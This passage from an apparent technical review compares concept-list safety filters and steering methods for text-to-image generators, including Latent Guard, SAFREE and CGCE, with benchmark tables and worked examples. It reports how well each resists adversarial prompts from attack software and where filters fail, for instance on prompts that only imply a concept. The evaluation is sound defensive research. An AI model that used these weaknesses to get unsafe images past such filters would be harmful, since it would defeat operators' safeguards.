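Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with four alternatives. The first was the word blacklist. The second, CLIPScore, measures the similarity between unmodified CLIP embeddings of the prompt and each concept. The third, BERTScore, does something similar with BERT, a general language model. The fourth was a chat model with 7 billion parameters, which they asked whether each prompt was unsafe, without giving it the list. Half the prompts in each test set were unsafe. The table gives accuracy, with the AUC in brackets for methods that have a threshold. "Seen" concepts were in the training data, and "unseen" ones were added to the list only for the test.

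| | Blacklist | CLIPScore | BERTScore | Language model | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, named outright | 80.5% | 62.8% (0.697) | 63.2% (0.783) | 74.7% | 86.8% (0.985) |
| Seen, synonym | 54.9% | 55.7% (0.587) | 54.9% (0.591) | 76.4% | 82.8% (0.914) |
| Seen, adversarial | 58.7% | 50.4% (0.504) | 50.9% (0.481) | 86.7% | 82.9% (0.908) |
| Unseen, named outright | 89.5% | 67.2% (0.733) | 73.9% (0.832) | 74.6% | 86.7% (0.944) |
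| Unseen, synonym | 48.2% | 57.2% (0.596) | 59.4% (0.622) | 75.7% | 82.4% (0.913) |
| Unseen, adversarial | 49.4% | 53.3% (0.560) | 51.2% (0.556) | 86.2% | 81.9% (0.915) |

Latent Guard's accuracy on concepts it did not see in training is within one percentage point of its accuracy on those it did, so an operator can add a concept of the same general kind without retraining and expect it to work about as well as the original ones. CLIPScore's poor results show that this depends on the trained layer and not just the encoder's embeddings.

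All 723 concepts are harmful, though, and the experiments do not test the paper's example of a new president's name. There is little reason to assume that a layer trained on violence and hate will detect a politician or a cartoon character equally well.

The blacklist beats Latent Guard when a prompt names an unseen concept outright, scoring 89.5% against 86.7%. The instructions to Mixtral required the exact word to appear in these prompts, which helps explain the result. If the blacklist caught essentially all of them, its mistakes were nearly all false alarms, on about 21% of the safe prompts. Under the same assumption, the longer list of 578 seen concepts raised false alarms on about 39%, since a harmless prompt is more likely to contain a string from a longer list.

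A carefully made word list can also outperform a trained classifier. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a keyword list on its own collection of risky prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, 11.9% of the prompts still produced a risky image after the keyword filter, against 17.0% after a trained text classifier and 79.0% with no filter. The gap between the keyword list and the classifier was widest for logos (2.3% against 62.7%) and cartoon characters (3.0% against 58.8%), presumably because the classifier had not been trained on copyright. However, the keyword list was written for these prompts, and the comparison leaves out false alarms. The list was also much weaker against invented words produced by attack software. Liu and colleagues recommend running a blacklist first, then Latent Guard on whatever passes.

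The language model outperforms Latent Guard on adversarial text by about four percentage points. Surprisingly, it does better on adversarial text than on prompts that name the concept outright, perhaps because a garbled string looks suspicious. It took 0.383 seconds per prompt, hundreds of times longer than Latent Guard. The model was small by current standards, and later results suggest that a larger one would have done better.

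Latent Guard's layer ranks prompts better than any single threshold can classify them. On prompts that name seen concepts outright, its AUC is 0.985 but its accuracy is only 86.8%. A threshold chosen for that test alone would normally get well over 90% right. Liu and colleagues instead used one threshold for all six tests, as a real service would have to, and it could not suit both plain and disguised prompts.

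### Prompts from outside CoPro

Liu and colleagues also tested Latent Guard, with its list of 578 concepts, on two sets of prompts they had not written. The first came from *Unsafe Diffusion*. The second, I2P++, combined I2P's prompts from real users with harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Latent Guard classified 79.4% of the first set and 70.1% of the second correctly, compared with 75.2% and 65.0% for the language model. A conventional classifier trained on the same data as Latent Guard also scored lower on both sets.

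These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned each method's threshold separately on each collection, while an operator facing new traffic has no labelled prompts to tune on. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell to 0.873 on *Unsafe Diffusion* and 0.749 on I2P++.

Latent Guard also reduced the share of images that automatic detectors judged inappropriate, from 47.1% without a filter to 2.9% on *Unsafe Diffusion* and from 36.5% to 6.6% on I2P. But the test counts a blocked prompt as a blank image, so a filter that blocked everything would score zero. Given an AUC of only 0.749, the large reduction on I2P probably came with many false alarms.

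### Shrinking the list

Liu and colleagues tested whether Latent Guard uses its concept list by deleting a random part of the list and measuring accuracy again. The last two columns come from the same test on CoPro, using prompts that name a concept explicitly.

| Share of the list kept | *Unsafe Diffusion* | I2P++ | CoPro, seen concepts | CoPro, unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.4% | 70.1% | 86.8% | 86.7% |
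| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 86.1% | 80.9% |
| 25% | 56.0% | 59.6% | 84.9% | 74.0% |
| 10% | 54.8% | 56.1% | 81.0% | 62.0% |

The filter performs much worse on the outside collections when concepts are removed from its list. With half the list, its performance on *Unsafe Diffusion* drops by nearly 20 percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the filter depends on the list and that operators can therefore change its behaviour by editing it. Operators who write a short list can also expect weaker coverage of real prompts, because the filter's coverage came from having hundreds of entries.

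In the column for seen concepts, however, accuracy was still 81.0% with only 58 of the 578 concepts left. Half of the prompts were safe, so even if the filter raised no false alarms, it must have blocked at least 62% of the unsafe prompts. Only about a tenth of the unsafe prompts can have been about the 58 remaining concepts, so the filter must still have blocked more than half of the prompts about concepts removed from the list.

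The test counts those blocks as correct because the labels did not change when the list did. They would be mistakes for an operator who deleted a concept to permit it. So the experiment shows that entries help catch prompts, but it does not show that deleting an entry lets the matching prompts through.

The leftover blocking may occur because many concepts are similar to others on the list, so a prompt about a deleted concept may still be near another entry. The layer may also have learned to recognise harmful content in general. Liu and colleagues plotted its embeddings and found that safe and unsafe prompts formed separate groups, which they call surprising because the layer was trained only to match prompts with concepts. The steeper fall for unseen concepts fits both explanations. A tenth of that list is only 14 or 15 entries, which leaves fewer similar concepts, and the layer was not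 trained on the concepts in that list.

### Cost and the tie to one encoder

The layer has about 1.3 million parameters and trains in about 30 minutes. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes around 1 millisecond and 13 megabytes of memory, because the service can compute the concepts' embeddings in advance. With up to 3,000 concepts, the slowest setting took about 35 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds Stable Diffusion needs to generate an image.

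The half hour doesn't include generating the training prompts. Liu and colleagues advise commercial services to generate their own, because attackers can study the published weights and because prompts written by a language model may differ from what customers type. Covering many concepts matters more than most ways of reducing this work. When Liu and colleagues trained on 75 concepts instead of 578, the AUC on unseen concepts that prompts named explicitly fell from 0.944 to 0.884.

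The layer also works only with the encoder it was trained for, so the researchers retrained it for OpenCLIP ViT-H, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, to test how well the design carries over. Accuracy on unseen concepts dropped from 86.7% to 84.0% for concepts named outright and from 82.4% to 77.9% for synonyms. This is encouraging, but many newer generators use language models as encoders, and these differ from CLIP much more than OpenCLIP does.

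### Independent tests

Other researchers have since used Latent Guard as a baseline for their own detectors, and it has done much worse in their tests than it did on CoPro. In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) tested it on ViSU, a set of safe and harmful prompts with closely matched content. Latent Guard caught 52% of the harmful prompts with a precision of 79%, which implies it wrongly flagged about 14% of the safe ones. It also blocked 16% of ordinary COCO captions and caught only 35% of prompts from a version of I2P.

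Their own detector, HyPE, caught 98% of the harmful prompts in ViSU and blocked about 1% of the COCO captions. It had an advantage on ViSU because it was trained on that dataset's safe prompts. HyPE has no list to edit, because it learns a boundary around harmless prompts and flags everything outside it.

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Latent Guard caught an average of 40% to 43% of the violating prompts, depending on the generator, with the false positive rate held at 5%. It caught 52% to 66% of the prompts in three collections of nudity prompts made with attack software, and 19% to 25% of those in I2P.

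In both teams' tests, the filter missed most of the prompts from real users. One likely reason is that many of these prompts never state the concept, so a concept list has nothing to match, however good the embeddings are. Zhang and colleagues argue that prompts in older collections such as I2P are often so unclear that they produce risky images mainly through the generator's randomness.

Li and colleagues also tested the filters on 1,600 harmless prompts chosen because they resemble unsafe ones, which CoPro doesn't include. Latent Guard wrongly flagged 16.4% of them with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 14.2% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. That is about three times its rate on ordinary prompts in the other test, but the two other prompt filters flagged between 26% and 38% of these prompts. Matching specific concepts may cause fewer false alarms on borderline prompts than judging harm in general.

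Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025) come closest to a replication with new training data in *ConceptGuard*. They trained Latent Guard on prompts for 200 concepts of their own and paired it with a simple image check, since they were studying video generators that take both text and images. When only the text was unsafe, this combination correctly classified 99.7% of cases where the prompt named the concept, 99.6% with synonyms and 98.3% with adversarial text. On a benchmark built from someone else's prompts, accuracy fell to 86.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model ten times the size of the language model in the original comparison, reached 93.7% on that benchmark.

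### Successors that keep a list

ConceptGuard extends Latent Guard's design to prompts that include an image. It embeds the image and text with CLIP, fuses the embeddings, and uses each listed concept as a query to pick out the relevant parts. Like Latent Guard's, its contrastive loss pushes each concept away from safe rewrites and from inputs about other concepts. On the benchmark of outside prompts, Ma and colleagues report 96.0% accuracy across all combinations of safe and unsafe text and images, compared with 83.7% for Latent Guard and its image check.

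The output is a ranked list of the concepts detected, so an operator can see why the filter acted. In principle, adding a concept requires only its CLIP embedding, as in Latent Guard. But the main experiments use the same 200 concepts throughout, so they don't show how well the detector works after concepts are added or removed.

*CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) reverses the direction of the attention, using the prompt's tokens as queries and the concept's tokens as keys and values. This gives every word in the prompt its own score for how strongly it relates to the concept. The classifier takes the concept as an input phrase, such as "Van Gogh", but an operator can't simply type in another one, because Nguyen and Patel train a separate classifier for each concept, on 1,000 pairs of prompts with and without it.

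After that training, the classifier for nudity detected over 99% of more than 3,000 test prompts. It also flagged 7.2% of harmless COCO captions with CLIP's embeddings and 11.3% with those of T5, a language model that several newer generators use as their encoder. The higher rate with T5 is weak evidence that a list-based filter may not perform the same with a new encoder, even after retraining.

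*Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) describes a more recent method that needs no training. The method stores pairs of phrases, one unsafe and one benign, and checks which phrase a prompt is closer to. It then uses the result to steer the image instead of blocking the request.

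## Steering generation away from a listed concept

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) showed that a plain text list could steer Stable Diffusion away from unwanted concepts. The list has 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty", and an operator changes the policy by editing the text. Stable Diffusion already runs each denoising step both with and without the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third run, with the list as the prompt, and pushes the latent away from the listed concepts wherever the user's prompt would move the image towards them. It has four preset strengths, and the stronger ones suppress more unsafe content but change the image more. For a nude figure, the medium setting tends to produce a bikini, and the stronger ones something closer to a dress. On I2P, the strongest setting cut the share of images that automatic detectors marked as inappropriate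 from 39% to 9%, and Schramowski and colleagues think most of the remaining 9% were false alarms. A simpler method, the negative prompt, replaces the empty prompt with the list's text and cut the share to 18%.

Safe Latent Diffusion computes its correction for every request. SAFREE, the best-known later method, finds the words in the prompt that are close in meaning to the listed concepts and changes only those words.

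### How SAFREE picks the words

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) edits the prompt's embedding without any training. The operator describes a concept with a set of keywords, which for nudity has 17 entries, including "Pornography". The text encoder turns each keyword into a vector, and these vectors span the concept subspace, the set of all their linear combinations. InGuard's editing step, SAGE, borrows this construction, so the projection matrix P is the one given earlier, and (I − P)**v** is the part of a vector **v** outside the concept subspace.

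SAFREE then leaves out one token at a time. For token i, it averages the embeddings of all the other tokens into a vector **p**₋ᵢ and measures how much of that average lies outside the subspace:

dᵢ = ‖(I − P)**p**₋ᵢ‖

If leaving out a word moves the rest of the prompt away from the concept, the word was probably pulling the prompt towards it. SAFREE flags token i when

dᵢ > (1 + α) × (the mean of the other tokens' distances)

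Yoon and colleagues set the sensitivity α to 0.01 in all their experiments, so SAFREE flags a token when its distance is more than 1% above the other tokens' average.

Suppose the concept direction is (1, 0, 0) and the prompt has three tokens, with embeddings (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (3, 0.2, 0.2). Only the third embedding has a component along the concept direction.

| Token left out | Average of the other two | Distance | 1.01 × mean of the other distances | Flagged? |
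|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.608 | 0.664 | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1.5, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.608 | 0.664 | No |
| (3, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | 0.614 | Yes |

SAFREE removes the concept part from the flagged token, which becomes (0, 0.2, 0.2), and leaves the other two tokens unchanged. It then projects the result onto the space spanned by the averages in the second column, to keep it close to what the prompt could plausibly contain. In this example the averages span all three dimensions, so the second projection changes nothing. In a real encoder, the second projection can bring back a little of the concept. SAGE avoids this by applying the two projections in the opposite order.

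The rule can also flag a harmless word. Change the third token to (3, 0, 0.6):

| Token left out | Average of the other two | Distance | 1.01 × mean of the other distances | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0, 0.8) | 0.800 | 0.652 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1.5, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.583 | 0.761 | No |
| (3, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | 0.698 | Yes |

The first token has no component along the concept, but SAFREE flags it because the other two tokens both point along the third axis and reinforce each other, which makes their average long. The mistake is harmless here, since removing the concept component from (0, 1, 0) does not change it. In a real encoder, an ordinary word usually overlaps a little with some of the 17 keywords, so a false flag would alter it. Raising α would not help in this case. At 0.03, SAFREE would release the third token, whose distance is about 2% above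 the average of the others, but still flag the first, which is 24% above. Such narrow margins matter because SAFREE changes a word fully or not at all. *InGuard* points out that a harmful word just below the threshold can go unchanged, while a harmless one just above it gets the full projection.

The distances also depend only on what lies outside the concept subspace. If the third token in the first example were (0, 0.2, 0.2), with no concept component, all three distances would stay the same and SAFREE would still flag it. The rule works to the extent that token embeddings have similar lengths, because a word with a large component inside the subspace then has a small one outside it. Since the rule compares each word only with the rest of the same prompt, it can also flag a word in a prompt unrelated to the list.

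### How many steps use the altered embedding

SAFREE uses the altered embedding for the first few denoising steps and then returns to the original. The last altered step is t′, rounded to a whole number:

t′ = γ × sigmoid(1 − cos(**p**, **p**_proj))

Here **p** is the original prompt embedding, **p**_proj is the same embedding with every token projected, and γ is 10. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The more the projection changes the prompt, the lower the cosine and the more steps SAFREE alters.

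However, the formula only lets t′ vary from 5 to 9. If the projection changes nothing, the cosine is 1 and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so t′ is 5. It rounds to 6 at a cosine of 0.5, to 7 at 0, and to 9 at −1, the lowest possible value. Yoon and colleagues' timing test used 100 steps, so SAFREE would have altered less than a tenth of them. That can still change the picture, because the picture's broad content settles early, as the experiment behind Wukong showed.

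A third component adjusts the generator's internal features during the same steps. It splits the features into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform, and shrinks the coarse values that the altered embedding has made larger than the original would. (Yoon and colleagues describe the opposite comparison in words, but their equation has it this way.)

Most of SAFREE's effect comes from the projection. On P4D, a set of prompts generated by attack software, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made an unsafe image 98.7% of the time. The projection alone reduced this to 41.7%. Limiting the projection to the early steps raised the rate to 46.1% but slightly improved the images. The full system reached 38.4%. Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing each flagged token with an empty one. This was about as safe but produced worse images, so they project flagged tokens instead of deleting them.

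### SAFREE compared with editing the weights

The main alternative to steering is concept erasure, which changes the generator's weights so that it no longer produces the concept. ESD fine-tunes the generator until the concept's name has much the same effect as an empty prompt. UCE computes new weights for the attention layers from a formula, while MACE modifies those layers through training.

Yoon and colleagues tested all of these on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity as the concept to avoid. Attack software produced all the prompt sets except I2P. The table gives the share of images that were unsafe.

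| Prompt set | No filter | Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | SAFREE | UCE | ESD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 11.5% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 14.0% | 2.3% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 74.2% | 38.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 14.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 57.0% | 11.4% | 33.1% | 52.8% | 7.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 83.7% | 58.5% | 86.7% | 87.3% | 18.3% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 47.9% | 28.2% | 43.0% | 76.1% | 17.6% |

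On every set, SAFREE was safer than Safe Latent Diffusion, UCE and ESD but less safe than MACE, which was safer by a wide margin on P4D and MMA-Diffusion.

Yoon and colleagues argue that MACE's images are worse as a result. They cite FID, which measures how much two collections of images differ statistically, with lower scores meaning a closer match. On everyday captions, MACE scored 52.2 and SAFREE 36.4. But they compared each method's images with those of unmodified Stable Diffusion, so the scores show how much a method changes the images, not whether it makes them worse. In their own comparison for CGCE, Nguyen and Patel measured FID against the COCO photographs. MACE scored 15.1, better than both unmodified Stable Diffusion (16.8) and SAFREE (19.6). In both teams' tests, though, MACE's images matched their prompts less well than SAFREE's.

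SAFREE is also slower, taking 9.85 seconds per image in Yoon and colleagues' test, against 6.78 for ESD, which adds no work after training. ESD's training took about 4,500 seconds, so a service with one fixed policy would make up for that time after roughly 1,500 images. UCE is even quicker to set up than ESD because it edits the weights in about a second, which is hardly slower than editing a list.

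An edited generator has one policy built in, so an operator who serves a children's product and a medical one would need a separate copy of the edited weights for each. To lift a restriction, the operator would have to go back to the original weights. With SAFREE, one generator can use a different keyword list for every request.

SAFREE also runs on newer generators without changes to their weights. With Stable Diffusion 3, it cut the share of unsafe images from 71.5% to 27.1% on P4D and from 52.8% to 16.5% on MMA-Diffusion. The drop on Ring-A-Bell was much smaller, from 64.6% to 43.0%.

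Artists' styles are a harder test of precision, because the filter should remove one style and leave similar ones unchanged. With "Van Gogh" on SAFREE's list, GPT-4o picked the right artist out of five names for 35% of the Van Gogh images, compared with 95% without a filter and 95% with UCE. SAFREE also changed the pictures in other artists' styles. On LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where 0 means identical, the change to those pictures was 0.31, compared with 0.05 for UCE. In Nguyen and Patel's repeat of the test, SAFREE changed Van Gogh pictures by 0.42 and the others by 0.38, so it altered the permitted styles nearly as much as the forbidden one. A rule that can flag words in any prompt would produce this pattern.

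### SAFREE in other teams' tests

Three teams proposing rival methods have retested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their results for Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts differ widely. The teams are Nguyen and Patel; Na, Kang and colleagues (*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025); and Tan, Cai and Asif (*Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, 2026).

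| Test | Unsafe without a filter | Unsafe with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 83.1% | 11.4% |
| Na and colleagues | 92% | 64% |
| Nguyen and Patel | 97.2% | 74.7% |
| Tan and colleagues | 74.7% | 8.8% |

The prompts probably explain much of the gap. Ring-A-Bell is a procedure for producing test prompts, so two teams can use quite different prompts under the same name. The teams also used different cutoffs for counting an image as unsafe. Nguyen and Patel required a nudity-detector confidence of 0.45, while Tan and colleagues required 0.60 for this set. An operator therefore can't assume that any of these percentages will carry over to other traffic. Comparisons within one test are more informative. In Nguyen and Patel's test, SAFREE missed most of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, while MACE let through 5.6% of them. On I2P, SAFREE reduced the unsafe share from 36.4% to 12.4%, and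 MACE reduced it to 6.0%.

SAFREE's results on newer generators vary even more. Nguyen and Patel found that it lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate from 83.9% to 58.1% on Stable Diffusion 3, but only from 97.2% to 87.9% on FLUX.1-dev. On I2P, it lowered FLUX's unsafe rate only from 38.6% to 37.8%. They attribute the small reductions on FLUX to its training, which taught it to strengthen the prompt's influence in a single pass. This leaves no separate pass without the prompt where a negative prompt could go. If they are right, part of SAFREE's effect on other generators comes from a negative prompt and not from the projection.

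Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that prompts that only imply a concept can get past SAFREE. A richer keyword list might help with some of them. For a test on newer generators, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes extracting SAFREE's keywords from written descriptions of harm categories. An operator with a written policy could do the same. But keywords cannot help when the unwanted content comes from the generator rather than the prompt.

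### Taking the score from somewhere else

SAFREE's score depends only on the text. Later methods obtain the score from a trained classifier, the generator's attention or a prediction of the finished picture, and this choice determines what an operator must supply for a new concept. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the method listed under that name in the table.

| Method | Source of the score | What it alters | Needed for a new concept |
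|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | Distance between text embeddings | Prompt embedding | Keywords |
| CGCE | Classifier trained on text embeddings | Prompt embedding | 1,000 prompt pairs and about 7 minutes of training |
| Detect-and-Guide | The generator's attention maps | Part of the latent | About eight annotated images and a tuned embedding |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | CLIP or a detector, on the predicted picture | Prompt embedding | A phrase, or a detector |
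| Modular Energy Steering | CLIP or a vision-language model, on the predicted picture | Latent | A phrase, or a reworded question |

**CGCE** uses the classifier described in the previous section, which outputs the probability that a prompt contains the concept. If the probability is above 0.5, CGCE computes the classifier's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the prompt's embedding would raise the probability fastest. It then moves the embedding the opposite way, making the largest changes to the embeddings of the words most related to the concept. It repeats this until the probability is low enough or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

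CGCE was much more effective than SAFREE in Nguyen and Patel's tests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it let through 3.9% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and 4.6% of I2P. On FLUX, it reduced the Ring-A-Bell rate to 0.7%. It took 2.76 seconds per image, almost the same as ESD at 2.73, while SAFREE took 4.02. Prompts below the threshold reach the generator unchanged, and with "Van Gogh" as the concept, pictures in other artists' styles were unchanged. The classifier wrongly flags some prompts, but the user then gets an edited picture instead of a refusal.

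The operator can also set the size of each edit. At a step size of 0.1, 19.7% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts still produced an unsafe image. At 1.5 none did, but images generated from ordinary prompts matched those prompts slightly less well. The best value varied with the concept. Nguyen and Patel used 1.0 for nudity, 0.15 for artistic style and 0.5 for objects, so a new concept needs some tuning as well as a new classifier. The operator can combine existing classifiers freely, because CGCE scales their gradients to the same length and then adds them.

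**Detect-and-Guide** detects the concept in the partly generated image. Like Wukong, it uses the generator's cross-attention, which it turns into a map of where the image matches a phrase. Li, Zhang and colleagues first used the phrase "nude person" unchanged, but the map spread into the background and also highlighted a cat, perhaps because a cat wears no clothes. They then tuned the phrase's embedding on five unsafe and three safe images, with masks marking the areas it should highlight. The generator's weights stayed fixed, but this is still training, and each new concept needs its own images and masks. An automatic segmentation tool can draw most of the masks.

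During generation, the method steers only the regions that the map highlights, and steers harder where the match is stronger or the region is larger. The rest of the picture stays close to what the user asked for. On 931 sexual prompts from I2P, with four images each, a detector found 86 exposed body parts, down from 1,070. It found 207 with the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion and 56 with MACE. On everyday captions, the method's images matched their prompts as well as unmodified Stable Diffusion's did, scoring 0.72 against 0.70, while MACE scored 0.59.

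Of the 86 remaining detections, 32 were male chests, which many policies would permit. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested only sexual content, so it is unclear how well eight images would work for a more varied concept, such as violence. They also found that steering often fails when a prompt triggers an image the generator has memorised, because the picture settles within about the first five steps, before the correction can have much effect.

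**Safe Text Embedding Guidance** scores a prediction of the finished picture. At a denoising step, it estimates the final image from the current latent, much as InGuard does, and passes the estimate to a safety function g, which returns a higher number for a safer picture. It then adjusts the prompt's embedding **c**:

**c** ← **c** + ρ∇g

The gradient ∇g is the direction in which changing the embedding would raise the safety score g fastest, and ρ sets how far to move. Any differentiable function that scores an image can serve as g. For nudity, Na and colleagues use a detector called NudeNet. For violence, they use the negative of the CLIP similarity between the image and a text about violence. For an artist's style, they use the image's similarity to "art" minus its similarity to the artist's name. Adding a new concept therefore takes only a phrase, if CLIP recognises the concept well enough.

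In Na and colleagues' test on nudity prompts, 79% to 92% of the images were safe, depending on the settings, against 36% with SAFREE. However, NudeNet both guided and judged the images, so part of this gain may come from satisfying that detector. The violence results are better evidence because CLIP guided the images and GPT-4o judged them. On FLUX, 11% of the images were safe without steering, and 28%, 53% and 70% were safe with similarity thresholds for steering of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16. As the threshold fell, the average similarity to the unsteered image also fell, from 0.85 to 0.60. As with the original Stable Diffusion filter, changing the CLIP similarity threshold by a few hundredths can turn a lenient policy into a strict one.

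The method barely changed other styles when it removed Van Gogh's. Pictures in those styles changed by 0.08 on the LPIPS scale, against 0.25 for SAFREE in the same test. Checking the predicted picture probably helps, because the filter has little to correct when that picture doesn't resemble a Van Gogh. However, computing gradients takes extra time and memory. Generating four images took 24 to 51 seconds instead of 16, and memory use rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes. Half-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers with fewer digits, halved the memory use without a clear loss of safety.

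**Modular Energy Steering** also scores the predicted picture, but it moves the latent instead of the prompt's embedding. Its CLIP version compares the picture with two lists: the phrases the operator wants to block, and 100 everyday classes such as "apple" and "bed". If the picture's similarities to the M blocked phrases are s₁ to s_M, the score for the blocked list is

L⁺ = log[(1/M) Σ exp(sₘ/τ)]

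where τ is a constant that CLIP learned in training, about 0.01. The everyday list gets a score L⁻ in the same way, and the method steers whenever L⁺ is larger. This resembles Espresso's comparison of an unacceptable phrase with an acceptable one, except that a whole list replaces each phrase.

Adding a concept means adding a phrase, but because the method divides by M, the number of phrases, a longer list can stop it from steering away from concepts already listed. For example, if a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to the only blocked phrase and L⁻ is 22, L⁺ is 0.25/0.01 = 25, and the method steers. Adding 20 phrases unrelated to the picture hardly changes the sum, but the method now divides it by 21. This lowers L⁺ by log 21, or about 3.04, to 21.96, and the steering stops even though the original phrase is still on the list. A clear match would still trigger steering, and Tan and colleagues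 report that the method suppressed up to nine celebrities at once, with two phrases for each. An operator with a list of hundreds should retest old entries after adding new ones.

The other version prompts a vision-language model with a question about whether the picture contains the concept and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers. The operator changes the policy by rewording the question. For nudity, the question was "Does this image contain revealing nudity or sexual content?"

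| Prompt set, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No filter | SAFREE | CLIP version | Vision-language version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 93.4% | 40.4% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 74.7% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.2% | 59.0% | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 67.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 7.8% |
| Seconds per image | 4.01 | 5.32 | 6.70 | 10.32 |

Both versions were much safer than SAFREE on P4D and MMA-Diffusion. The vision-language version was safer on all four sets, but took about two and a half times as long as unfiltered generation. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the quality of ordinary images barely changed, with an FID of 20.7 for the CLIP version and 20.5 without steering. On Stable Diffusion 3, the CLIP version still cut the share of unsafe images to between 14% and 22%, but the FID nearly doubled, from 29.0 to 56.3. Tan and colleagues call this slight degradation, which seems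 to understate it. They also noticed that steering sometimes adds fine, unwanted texture to images, and suggest the method needs further constraints to keep the latent on a natural path.

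## What the methods assume about concept embeddings

Developers train text encoders to match captions with images or to predict text. Filters with an editable list rely on properties that encoders aren't trained to have, such as separating nudity from gynaecology or scoring "gore" and "nude" on the same scale. The table lists six such assumptions and the filters that depend most on each.

| Assumption | Filters that depend on it most |
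|---|---|
| A few words locate a concept in the embedding space | All filters with a list of words or phrases |
| Similarity rises with the presence of the concept and little else | Filters that compare embeddings without safety training, such as Stable Diffusion's |
| Scores for different concepts can share a threshold | Latent Guard, and any list too long to tune entry by entry |
| Removing one concept spares the others | Steering methods such as SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion |
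| Harm sits in a part of the prompt that has a name | Word blacklists, Latent Guard and SAFREE |
| The encoder has learned the concept | Any filter to which an operator adds a new entry |

### Locating a concept with a few words

When an operator adds "gore" to the Stable Diffusion filter, the filter compares each picture with that word's embedding. The embedding does not lie among those of gory pictures, as it ideally would, because CLIP puts images and texts in two separate regions of its space. Researchers call the distance between the averages of the two regions the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that this distance stayed between 0.34 and 0.35 across four models with embeddings of 64 to 512 numbers.

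A little algebra shows how the gap affects a filter. CLIP's embeddings have length 1 after scaling, so their cosine similarity is the dot product. Write a picture's embedding as **m**_I + **v**, the average image embedding plus whatever is particular to this picture. Write a concept's embedding as **m**_T + **u** in the same way. Then

similarity = **m**_I · **m**_T + **v** · **m**_T + **m**_I · **u** + **v** · **u**

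Only the last term compares what is particular to the picture with what is particular to the concept. The first term is the same for every pair, and the gap keeps it low, which helps explain why the Stable Diffusion thresholds are only about 0.2. This constant is not a problem on its own, because the threshold can be set to account for it, but a threshold that works between two texts will not work between a text and an image. Filters that compare a prompt with a concept avoid the gap.

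Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to the contrastive loss in a high-dimensional space, and finds that fine-tuning can narrow it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes the gap to images containing far more information than their captions. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), nobody yet has a mechanistic account of it.

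Larger encoders do not reliably solve the problem. The main text of *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) describes a gap that mostly shrinks as the encoders grow, but a figure caption describes a U-shaped curve. According to its title, a larger text encoder can also make CLIP worse at tasks it was not specifically trained for.

The words used to name a concept can also represent it poorly. Espresso replaced harmless pictures when given the word "Nemo", and Detect-and-Guide highlighted a cat when given "nude person". More specific words fixed the problem in Espresso, but Detect-and-Guide needed a tuned embedding.

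### What else moves the score

The term **v** · **m**_T depends on the picture but not on the concept, so some pictures score higher against every text. Espresso removes this term by subtracting one similarity from another, but this cannot remove an unwanted association between a picture and one particular concept, such as the one that made Stable Diffusion's filter block a politician in a swimsuit.

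When a filter scores a prompt, words unrelated to the concept also affect the score, so Liu and colleagues trained a layer to pick out the relevant words. CLIPScore, which has no such layer, was no better than guessing on adversarial prompts.

Similarity scores can track the content of generated images only loosely. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) asked people whether 600 images satisfied short prompts about colours, materials and positions, some of them negated, such as "a non-red cup". They then measured how closely the rankings from automatic scores matched people's judgments, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement. Six scores based on similarity or on predicted human preference reached at most 0.28. The best vision-language model reached 0.63, and individual annotators reached 0.71 against the majority of the others. Prompts like these depend on details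 that CLIP handles badly, so similarity probably does better on a simpler question, such as whether a picture shows blood.

### One threshold for many concepts

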